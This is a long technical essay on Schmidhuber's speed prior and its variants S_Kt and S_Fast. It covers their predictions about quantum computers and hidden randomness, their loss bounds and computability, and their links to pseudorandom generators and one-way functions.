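So the expectation of a hidden generator comes from the second penalty on length. S_Kt also satisfies the 1/t postulate, but it gives no such reason to doubt that neutrons decay at random. This weakens the prediction considerably, because the argument about a programmer with limited resources does not justify penalizing length twice.

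Nobody has found such a generator. In 2000 Schmidhuber suggested that this might be because nobody had looked systematically, but he conceded that a search could fail even if the generator exists. Its output may look as random as the digits of pi. Gaps in the data also make the rule harder to find. The full sequence from 1 to 100 is easy to recognize, but an observer who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57 is unlikely to guess the rule. And because measuring a particle disturbs it, we may be unable to observe the states that the program computes. So no finite search can refute the prediction, although finding the generator would confirm it.

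### Predictions about the universe's age and about computers

If the history so far fits into the current phase of FAST, the chance that it continues into the next is at most one half. Schmidhuber infers from this that the probability of the universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n). Our universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so its chance of reaching 14 trillion years is at most one in 1,024. The inference assumes that later states are no easier to compute than early ones, and no observation made today can test the prediction.

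By 2002 Schmidhuber had predicted that large-scale quantum computation will not work well, because the program that computes the universe would need exponentially growing resources to compute it. Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and fully describing n qubits takes 2^n numbers. He also predicted that algorithms that depend on truly random inputs from the environment will not scale well in practice. This second prediction is hard to check, since most randomised software already runs on pseudorandom numbers and works.

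The later lecture published by Serious Science narrows the claim about quantum computers. Under the narrower claim, adiabatic machines, which solve a problem by changing a physical system slowly, and machines that simulate quantum systems may work well, and only universal machines of the sort that could break codes should fail. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the reason for the prediction, because in their general form both exempted kinds can do whatever a universal quantum computer can, and would require as much computation from the Great Programmer.

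The prior can be used to estimate how large a "large-scale" quantum computer must be before it is more likely to fail than to work, though Schmidhuber did not work this out. Suppose that simulating a working machine of n qubits multiplies the universe's running time by 2^n, and that 200 extra bits of program (an invented figure) could specify a way for big quantum computers to fail. Under S_Fast, success reduces the prior weight by a factor of 2^n and failure reduces it by a factor of 2^400, so failure is more probable only for machines of more than 400 qubits. Under S_Kt, the threshold is 200 qubits. Any realistic figure for the extra program length would leave machines of a few dozen qubits well below the threshold.

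### Bell tests and the algorithms they leave open

Bell tests limit how hidden generators could work. Two laboratories share pairs of entangled particles. In each round, each laboratory chooses one of two settings and records one of two outcomes. The round succeeds if the outcomes agree, except when both laboratories chose their second setting, in which case the outcomes must differ. If every particle carried its own generator and responded only to the setting in its own laboratory, at most 75% of rounds could succeed. Quantum theory allows about 85%. Three experiments published in 2015 exceeded the 75% limit with the main loopholes closed, which rules out local generators. Schmidhuber had expected regularities that might be non-local, so these results do not refute his prediction.

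However, a fast non-local generator has a further problem. Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, proved that two experimenters could use it to send messages faster than light. Suppose each outcome is a computable function of Alice's setting, Bob's setting and the round number. To pass a Bell test, the outcome on at least one side has to depend on the other side's setting in infinitely many rounds. If that side is Bob's and he knows the function, he could choose a setting at which his outcome reveals Alice's setting.

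Bob doesn't know the function, but he can learn it if he knows an upper limit on its running time. He runs a first-match search over all programs within that limit, and after finitely many mistakes he settles on one that works. To do this he has to know Alice's past settings, so the two agree beforehand on a schedule that mixes practice rounds, with known settings, and message rounds. They can't simply alternate, because the hidden algorithm could behave differently in the two kinds of round. The schedule has to be unpredictable to every program within the time limit, but a somewhat slower program can compute such a schedule. If Bob needs M rounds of T seconds each, the message travels faster than light whenever the laboratories are more than M × T light-seconds apart.

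Nobody has observed such a signal, and physicists have strong reasons to think that none is possible. Bendersky and colleagues also argue that the time limit is physically reasonable, because a system's mass limits how many computing steps it can make per second (about 5 × 10^50 for one kilogram, by their formula). Someone who accepts the speed prior has little reason to reject the limit, since on that view the hidden algorithm is probably fast.

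The protocol can't rule out every hidden algorithm. It would miss one slower than any time limit the experimenters think of, but S_Fast gives such an algorithm little weight. A more serious candidate is an algorithm that computes the experimenters' choices along with the outcomes. The protocol works only if the hidden algorithm can't predict the schedule, and a program that runs the whole universe also runs the computer on which Alice and Bob worked the schedule out. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) proves a related result that, for certain entangled states, if the sequence of settings is incompressible and no signalling is possible, then the outcomes are uncomputable, even for someone who has the settings. It follows that if the outcomes are computable and nobody can signal, the settings must be compressible. They are compressible in Schmidhuber's universe,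 where nobody's choices are random. Most physicists dislike this explanation because it lets the particles' behaviour depend on which experiment somebody is about to perform, and one could then explain away almost any result.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long Bob may take to learn. If he had to discard 2^80 programs, one per round, and each round took a microsecond, he would need 38 billion years, and the laboratories would have to be 38 billion light years apart for the message to outrun light. The conflict with the speed prior is therefore one of principle, since the absence of faster-than-light signals in real laboratories tells us very little about generators longer than about 80 bits.

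### Certified randomness and the state of quantum computing

Recent experiments can certify that numbers are random even when the machine that made them is untrusted. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025), a client uses a small random seed to generate difficult quantum circuits, sends them to a remote quantum computer, and checks the answers. The certificate depends on the assumption that no classical computer could produce such answers in the time allowed.

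The guarantee holds against cheaters who live in the universe and have limited computers. A program that computes the universe faces no deadline, since it can run for any length of time between two ticks of the universe's clock. A follow-up experiment, *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025), turned weak randomness into nearly perfect randomness on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine. The machine held its quantum states for about 0.9 seconds and received the choice of measurements only milliseconds before making them. But amplification needs some randomness to start from. If the universe contains none, the output only looks random.

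The same experiments are stronger evidence against the prediction about quantum computers. Helios ran random circuits on 64 qubits with 276 two-qubit gates at a fidelity of 0.586, where 1 would be perfect. Storing the full state of 64 qubits takes about 1.8 × 10^19 numbers. Such circuits are a form of universal quantum computing, which the lecture does not exempt from its prediction, and they work at this size. The experiments did not test code-breaking, and the 2025 paper on certified randomness puts the known quantum algorithms for practical problems far beyond near-term machines once error correction is counted.

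Whether bigger machines will work depends on their errors. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) reports that theorists had established by late 1996 that a noisy quantum computer can efficiently simulate a perfect one, as long as the noise is neither too strong nor too strongly correlated. For the prediction to come true, the noise has to violate that condition as machines grow. This has not happened up to 64 qubits, but by the estimate above, the speed prior doesn't predict failure at so small a size. The evidence leans against the prediction but doesn't yet test it on machines of the size it was meant to cover.

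### The objection from quantum mechanics

The prediction about quantum computers is a special case of a wider problem, which is the time a classical computer needs to simulate a quantum universe. Aaronson's *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* describes the observable universe as a system of about 10^122 qubits, if the cosmological constant is in fact constant. A classical computer could simulate this system, but tracking every component of the quantum state would take around 2^(10^122) steps. Even if a prior penalizes only the logarithm of the running time, the penalty is about 10^122 bits. A literal copy of every measurement anyone has ever recorded would take far fewer than 10^30 bits, and no experiment could produce enough data to offset the penalty.

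The speed prior's penalty on quantum mechanics seems to have nothing to do with whether the theory is true. Physicists accept the theory because its equations are short and its predictions are correct. It takes a lot of computation to simulate on a classical computer because of how classical computers work, and this would count against the theory only if nature ran on one.

*Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, a post on an internet forum, adopts a prior that penalises classical running time and argues that our existence is then evidence for two claims. The first is that classical computers can efficiently do whatever quantum computers can, which most complexity theorists doubt. The second is that the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, is false, because the number of branches to compute grows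 exponentially. The post suggests pilot-wave theory, which has a single history, as an alternative that needs less computation. The saving is smaller than it appears, because the full quantum state still guides the particles and a simulation has to compute that too.

A better reply is to count steps on a quantum computer instead of a classical Turing machine. One commenter on the post objects that classical Turing machines are a human convenience and not the simplest form of computation in nature. A quantum computer can simulate a quantum system in a number of steps polynomial in the system's size. Even if simulating 10^122 qubits took 10^244 steps, the square of the number of qubits, the time penalty would be about 810 bits, which the predictive success of quantum mechanics easily outweighs.

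Schmidhuber's most distinctive predictions depend on the assumption that the Great Programmer's computer is classical. Changing the universal machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, and Schmidhuber says that running the universe's program on a different machine from ours makes no essential difference to the speed prior either. That is right for machines that can simulate one another with a constant slowdown. But as far as anyone knows, a classical machine can't simulate a quantum one with only a constant slowdown, and here switching from a classical machine to a quantum one reduces the time penalty from 10^122 bits to under a thousand. A quantum machine also produces random outcomes when measured, so a prior built on one would give no reason to expect that a pseudorandom generator underlies beta decay or that quantum computers will run into trouble.

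Experiments can at least partly test that assumption. In *Me interviewed by John Horgan (the author of “The End of Science”)*, Aaronson says one of the main reasons for interest in quantum computing is that it tests quantum mechanics in a "regime of computational hardness" where nobody has probed it directly. He expects the theory to pass. If a machine with thousands of reliable qubits solved problems too hard for every known classical method, a defender of the classical speed prior could still conclude, as the forum post does, that a fast classical method must exist but hasn't been found yet.

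## A speed prior with proven prediction bounds

Before 2016, almost no proof existed that a speed prior predicts well. Schmidhuber had bounded the losses of S_Fast, but only for data drawn from another prior where S_Fast gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that prior gives it. Filan and colleagues proved the first bound for a broad class of ordinary sources, using their own variant S_Kt. S_Kt is the sum of 2^(−L)/t over all programs that print the data, where L is a program's length and t its running time.

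### The bound on extra loss

A predictor guesses each bit before seeing it and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the guess and the bit. In the simplest case a wrong guess costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. The S_Kt predictor makes whichever guess has the lowest expected loss according to S_Kt. An informed predictor does the same with the true probabilities, and its expected total loss over n bits is L*. The theorem states that

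extra loss of the S_Kt predictor ≤ 2D + 2√(L* × D),

where D is the expected natural logarithm of the true probability of the data divided by their probability under S_Kt. D grows no faster than a constant times log n.

The one condition on the source is that its probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time. This means that some algorithm can take any string x and compute its probability to within a constant factor, in a number of steps polynomial in the length of x.

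For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the informed predictor always guesses heads and is wrong 100,000 times in a million tosses. If D is 100 by then (an invented figure), the S_Kt predictor makes at most about 6,500 further errors, or 0.65% of the tosses. If D has risen to 114 after a hundred million tosses, the bound is about 68,000 further errors, or only 0.07% of the tosses. The constants depend on the source of the data, so nobody can calculate D without knowing something about that source.

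For a deterministic source, L* is zero and the square root disappears. The halving argument for the Solomonoff prior M carries over directly, and the limit on errors becomes the Kt value of the program that generates the data. Suppose that program has 1,000 bits and takes 10^30 steps for every bit it prints. Over a million bits, its Kt value is about 1,120, so the predictor makes at most about that many errors. Over a trillion bits, the limit is about 1,140. A simulation can therefore be extremely slow and raise the error limit only slightly, provided that its time per bit doesn't grow too fast.

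### Why the bound holds

S_Kt(x) is never much smaller than the true probability of x. The proof constructs one program that is short and fast enough for its weight alone to guarantee this bound.

For the coin, we can divide the line from 0 to 1 by giving the first nine tenths to heads and the rest to tails, then split each part in the same proportions for the second toss, and so on. The width of a record's interval is its probability, about 2^(−469) for a typical record of a thousand tosses. A machine reads a program bit by bit, and each bit halves the stretch of the line where the program can lie. The machine prints each outcome as soon as that stretch falls inside the outcome's interval. Any interval contains a stretch made by repeated halving that is at least a quarter as wide, so two extra bits are enough, and some input of about 471 bits prints the record.

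On the universal machine the program also needs an opening string that describes the coin and this decoding method. The string has a fixed length, however long the record grows. The decoder computes two probabilities per toss, each in polynomial time, and the universal machine is assumed to imitate the decoder with only a polynomial slowdown. For every source that meets the condition, then,

S_Kt(x) ≥ c × (true probability of x) / (a polynomial in n and in the number of bits read),

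with a constant c that depends on the source. The expected number of bits read is at most about n. Taking logarithms turns the polynomial into a multiple of log n, which gives the bound on D. A general theorem of Hutter's, valid for any prior, converts D into a bound on loss.

If a prior assigns the data a probability lower than the true one by at most a polynomial factor, its extra loss per prediction still goes to zero, because a total of order log n is spread over n predictions. An exponential factor does not guarantee this. For example, a prior that treats all strings of n bits as equally likely is within a factor of 2^n of every source, but it never learns from the data.

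Penalizing running time does weaken what S_Kt can guarantee, though. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so, as Leike points out, S_Kt(x) is at most M(x)/n for a string x of n bits. All strings of n bits together therefore have a weight of at most 1/n, and every infinite sequence has a weight of zero, including the one that actually occurs. Next-bit prediction still works, but the learning result Leike derives for S_Kt is weaker than the one for M. When the data come from a computable source, M's probabilities for every statement about the infinite future converge to the true ones. S_Kt's probabilities for the immediate future are wrong only a vanishing fraction of the time. This doesn't guarantee that, after a long run of zeros, S_Kt's probability that a 1 will ever appear is close to the true one.

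### Random data under S_Fast

If the source is deterministic, one program prints the whole sequence, so S_Fast's second penalty on program length only doubles a constant. Filan and colleagues show that S_Fast also makes only logarithmically many errors when that program runs in polynomial time.

With a random source, the program has to contain the individual outcomes, and S_Fast counts those bits twice too. The 469 bits for a thousand tosses of the coin become 938. The lower bound on S_Fast(x) is therefore the square of the true probability, divided by a polynomial, and the bound on D grows in proportion to n. With this bound, the loss formula allows about one extra error per toss, so it doesn't restrict the number of errors.

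The failed proof doesn't show that the claim is false, but Filan and colleagues suspect it is. Their published abstract lists the predictive properties of Schmidhuber's prior as an open question. Writing later in 2016, Leike knew of no result for S_Fast on random sources. Nobody appears to have settled the question in the ten years since.

A rough calculation that is not in the paper supports the suspicion. Suppose the programs that decode the coin make up nearly all of S_Fast's weight. Another head then multiplies the weight by 0.9², or 0.81, and another tail multiplies it by 0.1², or 0.01. After rescaling, S_Fast gives heads a probability of 98.8% instead of 90%.

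This does no harm if the predictor only has to name the more likely side. But suppose a wrong guess of heads has a loss of 1 and a wrong guess of tails has a loss of 0.05. With the true odds, guessing heads loses 0.1 on average and guessing tails loses 0.045, so tails is the better guess. At 98.8%, guessing heads looks better, and the predictor loses an extra 0.055 per toss forever. A bound like the one for S_Kt would rule this out. The example isn't a proof, because other programs in the sum could in principle correct the odds.

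### The time it takes to compute them

Both priors are computable, unlike M. The method runs the phases of Levin search, adds up the weights of all the programs found so far that print x, and stops once the programs not yet found can't change the total by more than a chosen percentage.

After phase k, the weight still missing from S_Fast(x) is at most 2^(−k). Since S_Fast(x) is at least about 2^(−2n) for any n-bit string x, slightly more than 2n phases are enough to make the missing weight small relative to S_Fast(x). Running them takes time exponential in n.

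S_Kt takes much longer to compute. After k phases, up to 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits may remain, each running for only k + 1 steps. Each has little weight, but their combined weight can be as much as 1/(k+1), which shrinks very slowly as k grows. To be sure of the total, the method needs a number of phases exponential in n, so its running time is doubly exponential.

For only ten bits of data and an accuracy of 10%, leaving out constant and polynomial factors, computing S_Fast takes 24 phases and under a billion steps. Computing S_Kt takes about 20,000 phases, and the number of steps has more than 6,000 digits. S_Kt counts program length only once, which leaves enough weight on long programs to cover random data. This gives it the better prediction theorem, but the same long programs make its sum slow to converge and therefore harder to compute.

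If some program prints the data in polynomial time, that program gives a lower bound on the prior, so the calculation can stop sooner. Filan and colleagues show that calculating the prior for both possible continuations of such a sequence then takes polynomial time for S_Fast and exponential time for S_Kt. A program can produce the unlikely continuation by running the program for the true one, counting to n, and printing the other bit. Writing down n takes about 2 log n bits, so this program's weight is also only polynomially small.

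"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the length of the data. The time for S_Fast also contains a factor of 2^(2L), where L is the length of the generating program. This factor is about a trillion for a 20-bit program and 2^1000 for a 500-bit program, so the result offers no practical way to predict a world whose laws take 500 bits to write down.

### The sequence that defeats every fast approximation

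Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm, whether or not it runs the phases, can compute either prior in polynomial time, even approximately. They use a supposed approximation to construct a counterexample to it, as Putnam does, but they also count the computation steps.

Suppose somebody has a program that computes S_Kt to within 10% in polynomial time. Let its length be 2,000 bits, and let it take n² steps on a string of n bits. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Build a sequence as follows:

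1. Ask the program for its values of the empty string followed by 0 and followed by 1.
2. Write down whichever bit has the lower value. If they are equal, write 1.
3. Repeat with the bits written so far, for as long as you like.

A predictor that guesses the bit with the higher value, and guesses 0 in a tie, is wrong on every bit.

But the sequence is easy to compute. The recipe adds perhaps 100 bits to the predictor's program, and a million bits take two evaluations each, about 2^59 steps in all. The sequence's Kt complexity is therefore about 2,160, so S_Kt gives the first million bits a weight of at least 2^(−2,160). Whenever the approximate predictor errs, the actual next bit has at most 55% of the current weight under the true S_Kt (50% if the approximation were perfect). Each error thus removes at least 0.86 bits of weight, so there can be at most about 2,500 errors. But the predictor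 errs on all million bits, which is a contradiction, so the predictor's program doesn't exist.

The same contradiction arises for any polynomial in place of n² and for any program length, because the number of errors grows in proportion to n and the limit grows only with log n. For S_Fast, which counts program length twice, the limit in the example is about 5,000 errors. The contradiction requires the adversarial sequence to be in the class that the prior predicts well. If the program takes exponential time, so does the sequence, and the limit on errors then grows in proportion to n, so there is no contradiction. A prior that predicts every polynomial-time sequence therefore cannot be computed in polynomial time, just as M predicts every computable sequence and is not computable.

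Using such a prior requires a cruder approximation. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) cuts the speed prior off after a fixed running time and states that the result may not converge to the full prior.

The loss bound barely weakens if an approximation is within 10% of the exact value for every string, as in the argument above, but a trained predictor is usually close only on average. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose average excess log loss relative to a mixture is at most η bits. Averaged over all sources by their prior weights, such a predictor has an extra error of the order of η. For a single source of weight w, the extra error can reach the order of η/w.

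To construct their worst case, we can pick a stretch of data to which the mixture gives a probability of 2^(−30) and replace the next ten million forecasts with coin tosses. This adds less than 0.01 bits to the average loss, because the stretch is so improbable under the mixture. But in the world that produces that stretch, all ten million forecasts are useless. Li and Teng's mixtures don't penalize computation time, but the η/w bound holds for mixtures generally, and S_Kt gives a small weight to a source with a long description or a slow program. So a good average score is weak evidence that a predictor does well in a complicated world.

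### How fast a slow world loses its weight

None of these theorems addresses which program has the most weight. The loss bound assumes that a fast estimator of the data's probabilities exists, and the proof uses that estimator whether or not it resembles the process that produced the data. Under both S_Kt and S_Fast, needlessly slow programs lose their share of the weight as the data grow, which is more relevant to whether the prior returns the world.

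The proof starts with a fast program of length L that prints the first n bits in f(n) steps. Its weight is at least 2^(−L)/f(n). Programs that need at least g(n) steps have a total weight of at most 1/g(n), because the factors 2^(−length) sum to at most one. The ratio of their total weight to the fast program's is therefore at most 2^L × f(n)/g(n), which goes to zero as n grows if g grows faster than f.

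The decline is very gradual, so it doesn't necessarily rule out simulations. Suppose a world program takes n³ steps to print n bits, and an equally accurate predictor program takes n steps.

| Data | Time charge, world program | Time charge, predictor program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 30 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| 1 million bits | 60 bits | 20 bits | 40 bits |
| 1 billion bits | 90 bits | 30 bits | 60 bits |
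| 1 trillion bits | 120 bits | 40 bits | 80 bits |

At a million bits of data, the world program runs a trillion times longer than the predictor, which adds a penalty of about 40 bits, the length of five typed characters. The world program still has more weight if its code is more than 40 bits shorter than the predictor's. If its code is 100 bits shorter, it keeps more weight until there are 2^50 bits of data, or 2^100 under S_Fast.

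The assumption that the predictor is equally accurate is also strong. Specifying a position in a million bits takes about 20 bits, so correcting two wrong predictions would add about 40 bits to the predictor and cancel its advantage in speed.

If a simulation is slower than the predictor by only a constant factor, its weight relative to the predictor doesn't shrink as the data grows. A simulation that takes 10^18 steps per bit of data, where the predictor takes one, has a speed penalty about 60 bits larger, however long the data is. Many physical simulations have a constant slowdown, because the computation needed to advance the world by one second doesn't depend on how long somebody has been recording it. The limit theorem therefore doesn't settle the comparison for them. In this example, the simulation gets more weight than the predictor only if its program is more than about 60 bits shorter.

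A logarithmic penalty on running time does become severe when running times are extreme. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) studies how likely a string is to have a shorter description than any found so far, one that only a much longer computation would reveal. In the paper's model, the time needed grows like the busy beaver function, which gives the longest running time of any halting program of a given size and grows faster than every computable function. Even the logarithm of such a number is huge, so under a speed prior the probability of such a description is practically zero.

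### Choosing the time limit first

S_Kt needs no time limit chosen in advance, but is very hard to compute as a result. The earlier approach in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences* (Vovk, 1989), as Filan and colleagues describe it, fixes two functions in advance: one limits how many steps a source's program may take to compute the probability of n bits of data, and the other limits how many bits of the program the computation may read. The program may be infinitely long. If the time limit is polynomial, the reading limit is logarithmic, and both are easy to compute, then a single polynomial-time predictor succeeds on every source within the limits.

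The adversarial argument doesn't apply to this predictor, because the sequence built against it falls outside the limits. But Vovk's limits work as a hard time cap, so the predictor can't learn sources that are even slightly too slow. With a limit of n² steps, the guarantee covers the predictor program in the table above but excludes the world program at every length, even if the world program is 500 bits shorter. Under S_Kt, that advantage would have kept the world program in the lead for any amount of data anyone could store.

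In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) also fix the time limit first, and ask what would make such a prior practical. They start from the output of a universal machine that runs on random bits for at most t steps, with no penalty for slower programs within that limit. Their theorem assumes an efficient algorithm that can tell strings that have a short, fast program from strings that have no short program at all. Given such an algorithm, one can predict data from any source with a short program that runs within the limit, and the prediction takes time polynomial in t and the other quantities involved.

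Even with such an algorithm, conditioning on the entire past would be too slow. The known method takes time exponential in the record's computational depth, which is the number of bits by which its shortest description is shorter than the shortest one that runs quickly. A long record from a source with an s-bit program can have a depth on the order of s. The predictor therefore divides the record into blocks and conditions only on the beginning of the current block. It receives all the earlier blocks as background information that doesn't count toward description length. Because the total depth is limited, the average block adds little depth given the earlier ones, so prediction is fast enough for most blocks.

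The method outputs probabilities for the next few bits and doesn't identify a program, even when the source is a complete simulated world. It also relies on the doubtful assumption that an algorithm can recognise every string that has a short, fast program. If such an algorithm existed, there would be no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. If one-way functions do exist, as cryptographers believe, some sources run quickly but can't be predicted by any efficient method.

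## Data from a pseudorandom generator

A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits, which no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses. The generator and its seed together form a short, fast world program that reproduces the string exactly, while no fast predictor does noticeably better than guessing. A prior that penalises running time therefore favours the world program, although that program is hard to find.

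### Stretching a seed

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a generator in everyday use, the one in JAX, a software library for numerical computing. JAX makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Anyone who has the key can compute the billionth number directly, but the numbers look like noise to everyone else.

A test is any algorithm that reads a string and outputs yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes on the generator's strings and on coin tosses. The generator is pseudorandom if, as the seed length k grows, every polynomial-time test has an advantage that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k. The definition has to allow a small advantage because a test could guess one seed and check whether it produces the string.

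Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator passes all these tests exactly when no polynomial-time algorithm can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. A predictor that was right 51% of the time could serve as a test, because it would get about 510,000 of a million generated bits right. On coin tosses it would get about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. Conversely, a test that the generator fails can be used to build a predictor. The proof uses strings whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are coin tosses. If the test has advantage a between i = 0 and i = n, then at least one of the n steps between them contributes a/n or more, and the test's output at that step helps to predict the bit that changed.

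Generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Given the output of a one-way function on a random input, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. A generator is one-way, since anyone who could work back from output to seed could distinguish its outputs from random strings. Conversely, Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to build a generator from any one-way function.

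All this assumes that the seed is random. Many programmers type in 42, which anyone trying the whole numbers in order from 0 would find on the 43rd attempt.

### The generator's share of the prior

Let the generator's code take c bits, and let it print n bits of data x in t(n) steps, where t is a polynomial. The generator's code followed by the seed is one of the programs in the sum for S_Kt, so

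S_Kt(x) ≥ 2^(−(c+k)) / t(n).

The log loss on a bit is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave it. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their log losses add up, and the total is at most −log2 S_Kt(x). Therefore

total log loss ≤ c + k + log2 t(n) = c + k + O(log n).

A hypothetical generator has 2,000 bits of code and a 128-bit seed, and takes 1,000 steps to output each bit. Generating a million bits takes 10^9 steps, which adds about 30 bits, so the total loss is at most about 2,158 bits. A forecaster who gives every bit a probability of one half loses a million bits.

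S_Kt's predictions improve suddenly. Suppose that programs that copy out the data are 30 bits longer than the data and take one step per bit. After 100 bits of data, they lead the generator, which is the world program here, by about 2,000 bits, and S_Kt gives the next bit a probability of about one half. Each further bit of data reduces their lead by one bit. The generator catches up at about 2,108 bits, and ten bits later it has a thousand times their weight. About half of S_Kt's first 2,100 guesses are wrong, but almost all of its later guesses are right. At a million bits, the generator leads by about 998,000 bits.

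The data identify the seed much earlier. If outputs from different seeds differ as much as random strings do, the chance that any wrong seed still fits after 150 bits is about one in four million. It takes about 1,950 more bits of data before the generator's code saves as many bits as it adds.

The form of the time penalty hardly matters here. S_Fast counts the length of both programs twice, which barely moves the crossing point, and any hard time cap of at least 10^9 steps allows the generator. The definition of "the world" matters more. The winning program contains an algorithm and a seed but nothing about the computer that ran them. If "the world" means that physical computer, with its chips and power supply, the program is only a predictor.

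### Finding the seed

Levin search would need up to 2^2159 steps to reach this program from scratch. Most of that exponent comes from the length of the generator's code. A searcher may already know this code from a published standard, or a trained model may have learned to write it in a few bits. But the seed came from coin tosses, so training on past examples can't shorten its code. A searcher who knows the generator still has up to 2^128 seeds to try.

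Each trial is short because a wrong seed's output usually differs from the data within a few bits. Suppose a machine tests 10^18 seeds per second, again an invented figure.

| Seed length | Kt cost of the world program at a million bits | Seeds to try | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 2,070 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 microsecond |
| 80 bits | about 2,110 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2 weeks |
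| 128 bits | about 2,158 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^13 years |
| 256 bits | about 2,286 | 1.2 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^51 years |

Each extra bit of seed adds at most one bit to the prior's loss over the whole run, but doubles the searcher's work. Filan and colleagues' proof that S_Fast takes only polynomial time on sequences like this one doesn't remove this exponential growth, because that time includes a factor of 2^(2L) for a program of L bits, which is 2^4256 here.

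### Time to run and time to search

A time-charged prior penalizes a program for its running time, with no separate penalty for the time somebody would need to discover it. Predictions depend only on the relative weights of the programs that fit the data, so a program with a prior weight of 2^(−2158) can hold practically all the remaining weight once the other fitting programs together have far less. A program's Kt complexity is also roughly the logarithm of the work Levin search does to reach it, but that work does not shrink in the same way when other programs drop out, because the search still has to run every step.

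A search with a deadline returns the best code it has found in time. For these data, that code is a literal copy, which corresponds to forecasting each bit as a fair coin flip. This forecast is right by any standard the searcher can apply, because no polynomial-time predictor can do more than negligibly better. Finzi and colleagues likewise prove that no polynomial-time model fixed before the seed is chosen can encode the n-bit output in noticeably fewer than n bits on average.

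"Fair coin" is a false description of the source, because the seed determines every bit and anyone who had it could predict every bit. The searcher can't tell from the data whether the source is random or a generator with a long seed. Schmidhuber's proposed generator behind neutron decay could go undetected for the same reason.

### Universal extrapolation

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, argued that universal extrapolation is possible "precisely when cryptography is not", that is, if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Their prior, M_T(x), is the Solomonoff prior M(x) with every run stopped after T steps. Universal extrapolation means estimating M_T(x) in polynomial time, as accurately as desired, for almost all data from any unknown source that runs within T steps.

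A secure generator rules it out, because a good estimate of M_T would separate the generator's strings from coin tosses. The opposite direction turns prediction into a problem of inverting a function:

1. Running the machine on a given input is easy. If one-way functions don't exist, it is also easy, on average, to go backwards from an output to some input that produces it.
2. Suppose a fraction 2^(−m) of all inputs make the machine print x. A random sample of far fewer than 2^m inputs probably contains none of them, and a much larger sample probably contains at least one.
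3. Using a simple algebraic formula to define samples of 2, 4, 8 and more inputs, look for the smallest sample in which inversion finds an input that prints x. Its size gives m to within three bits for at least two thirds of the random choices in the formula.
4. An error of three bits is a factor of eight, too crude for forecasting. A further lemma reduces the error to any chosen percentage, and forecasts then follow from M_T as they do from M.

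The result is different if the prior caps memory instead of time. An algorithm can then compute the prior in about as much memory as the cap allows, by running the programs one after another in the same space. A searcher with roughly as much memory as the source can therefore predict it, though the calculation may take time exponential in the memory. With a time cap, a searcher may fail even with a polynomial multiple of the source's time.

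*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the theorem in a form that closely fits this case. Extrapolation here means taking the output of a fast random process and drawing at random one of the seeds that could have produced it. Only one seed fits a million bits from the generator above, so extrapolating from them would mean recovering the key.

The 1990 paper left the proofs for a later version. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) worked out the idea in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. They proved that one-way functions do not exist if and only if a single fast learner can predict every source with a randomly chosen hidden starting state, even if the source changes as it runs. (The precise statement concerns functions that are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths.) The number of observations the learner needs grows in proportion to the number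 of hidden bits. The generator's hidden state is its seed, so the learner would need about as many observations per bit of the seed as the ideal prior does, and it would run in a reasonable time.

### The shortest program that runs in time

K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a polynomial in the length of x. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every polynomial-time algorithm computes K^t incorrectly on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings.

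An algorithm that computed K^t for every string could distinguish any generator's output from coin tosses, because K^t would be at most c + k for the generator's strings and nearly n for coin tosses. But an algorithm that errs on a small share of strings might err on all of the generator's outputs, since a 128-bit seed can produce only 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits. Liu and Pass therefore constructed generators that stretch the seed by only a few bits and lose almost none of its randomness. These generators' outputs make up so large a share of all strings that the algorithm can't err on all of them.

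The proof of the converse uses a function that reads a number ℓ and a string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with the result. Anyone who could invert this function could find the shortest program that outputs x within t steps by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion produced an input. So finding the program is as hard, on average, as finding its length. A fast search for the shortest program that runs within t steps can therefore succeed on nearly all strings only if one-way functions don't exist.

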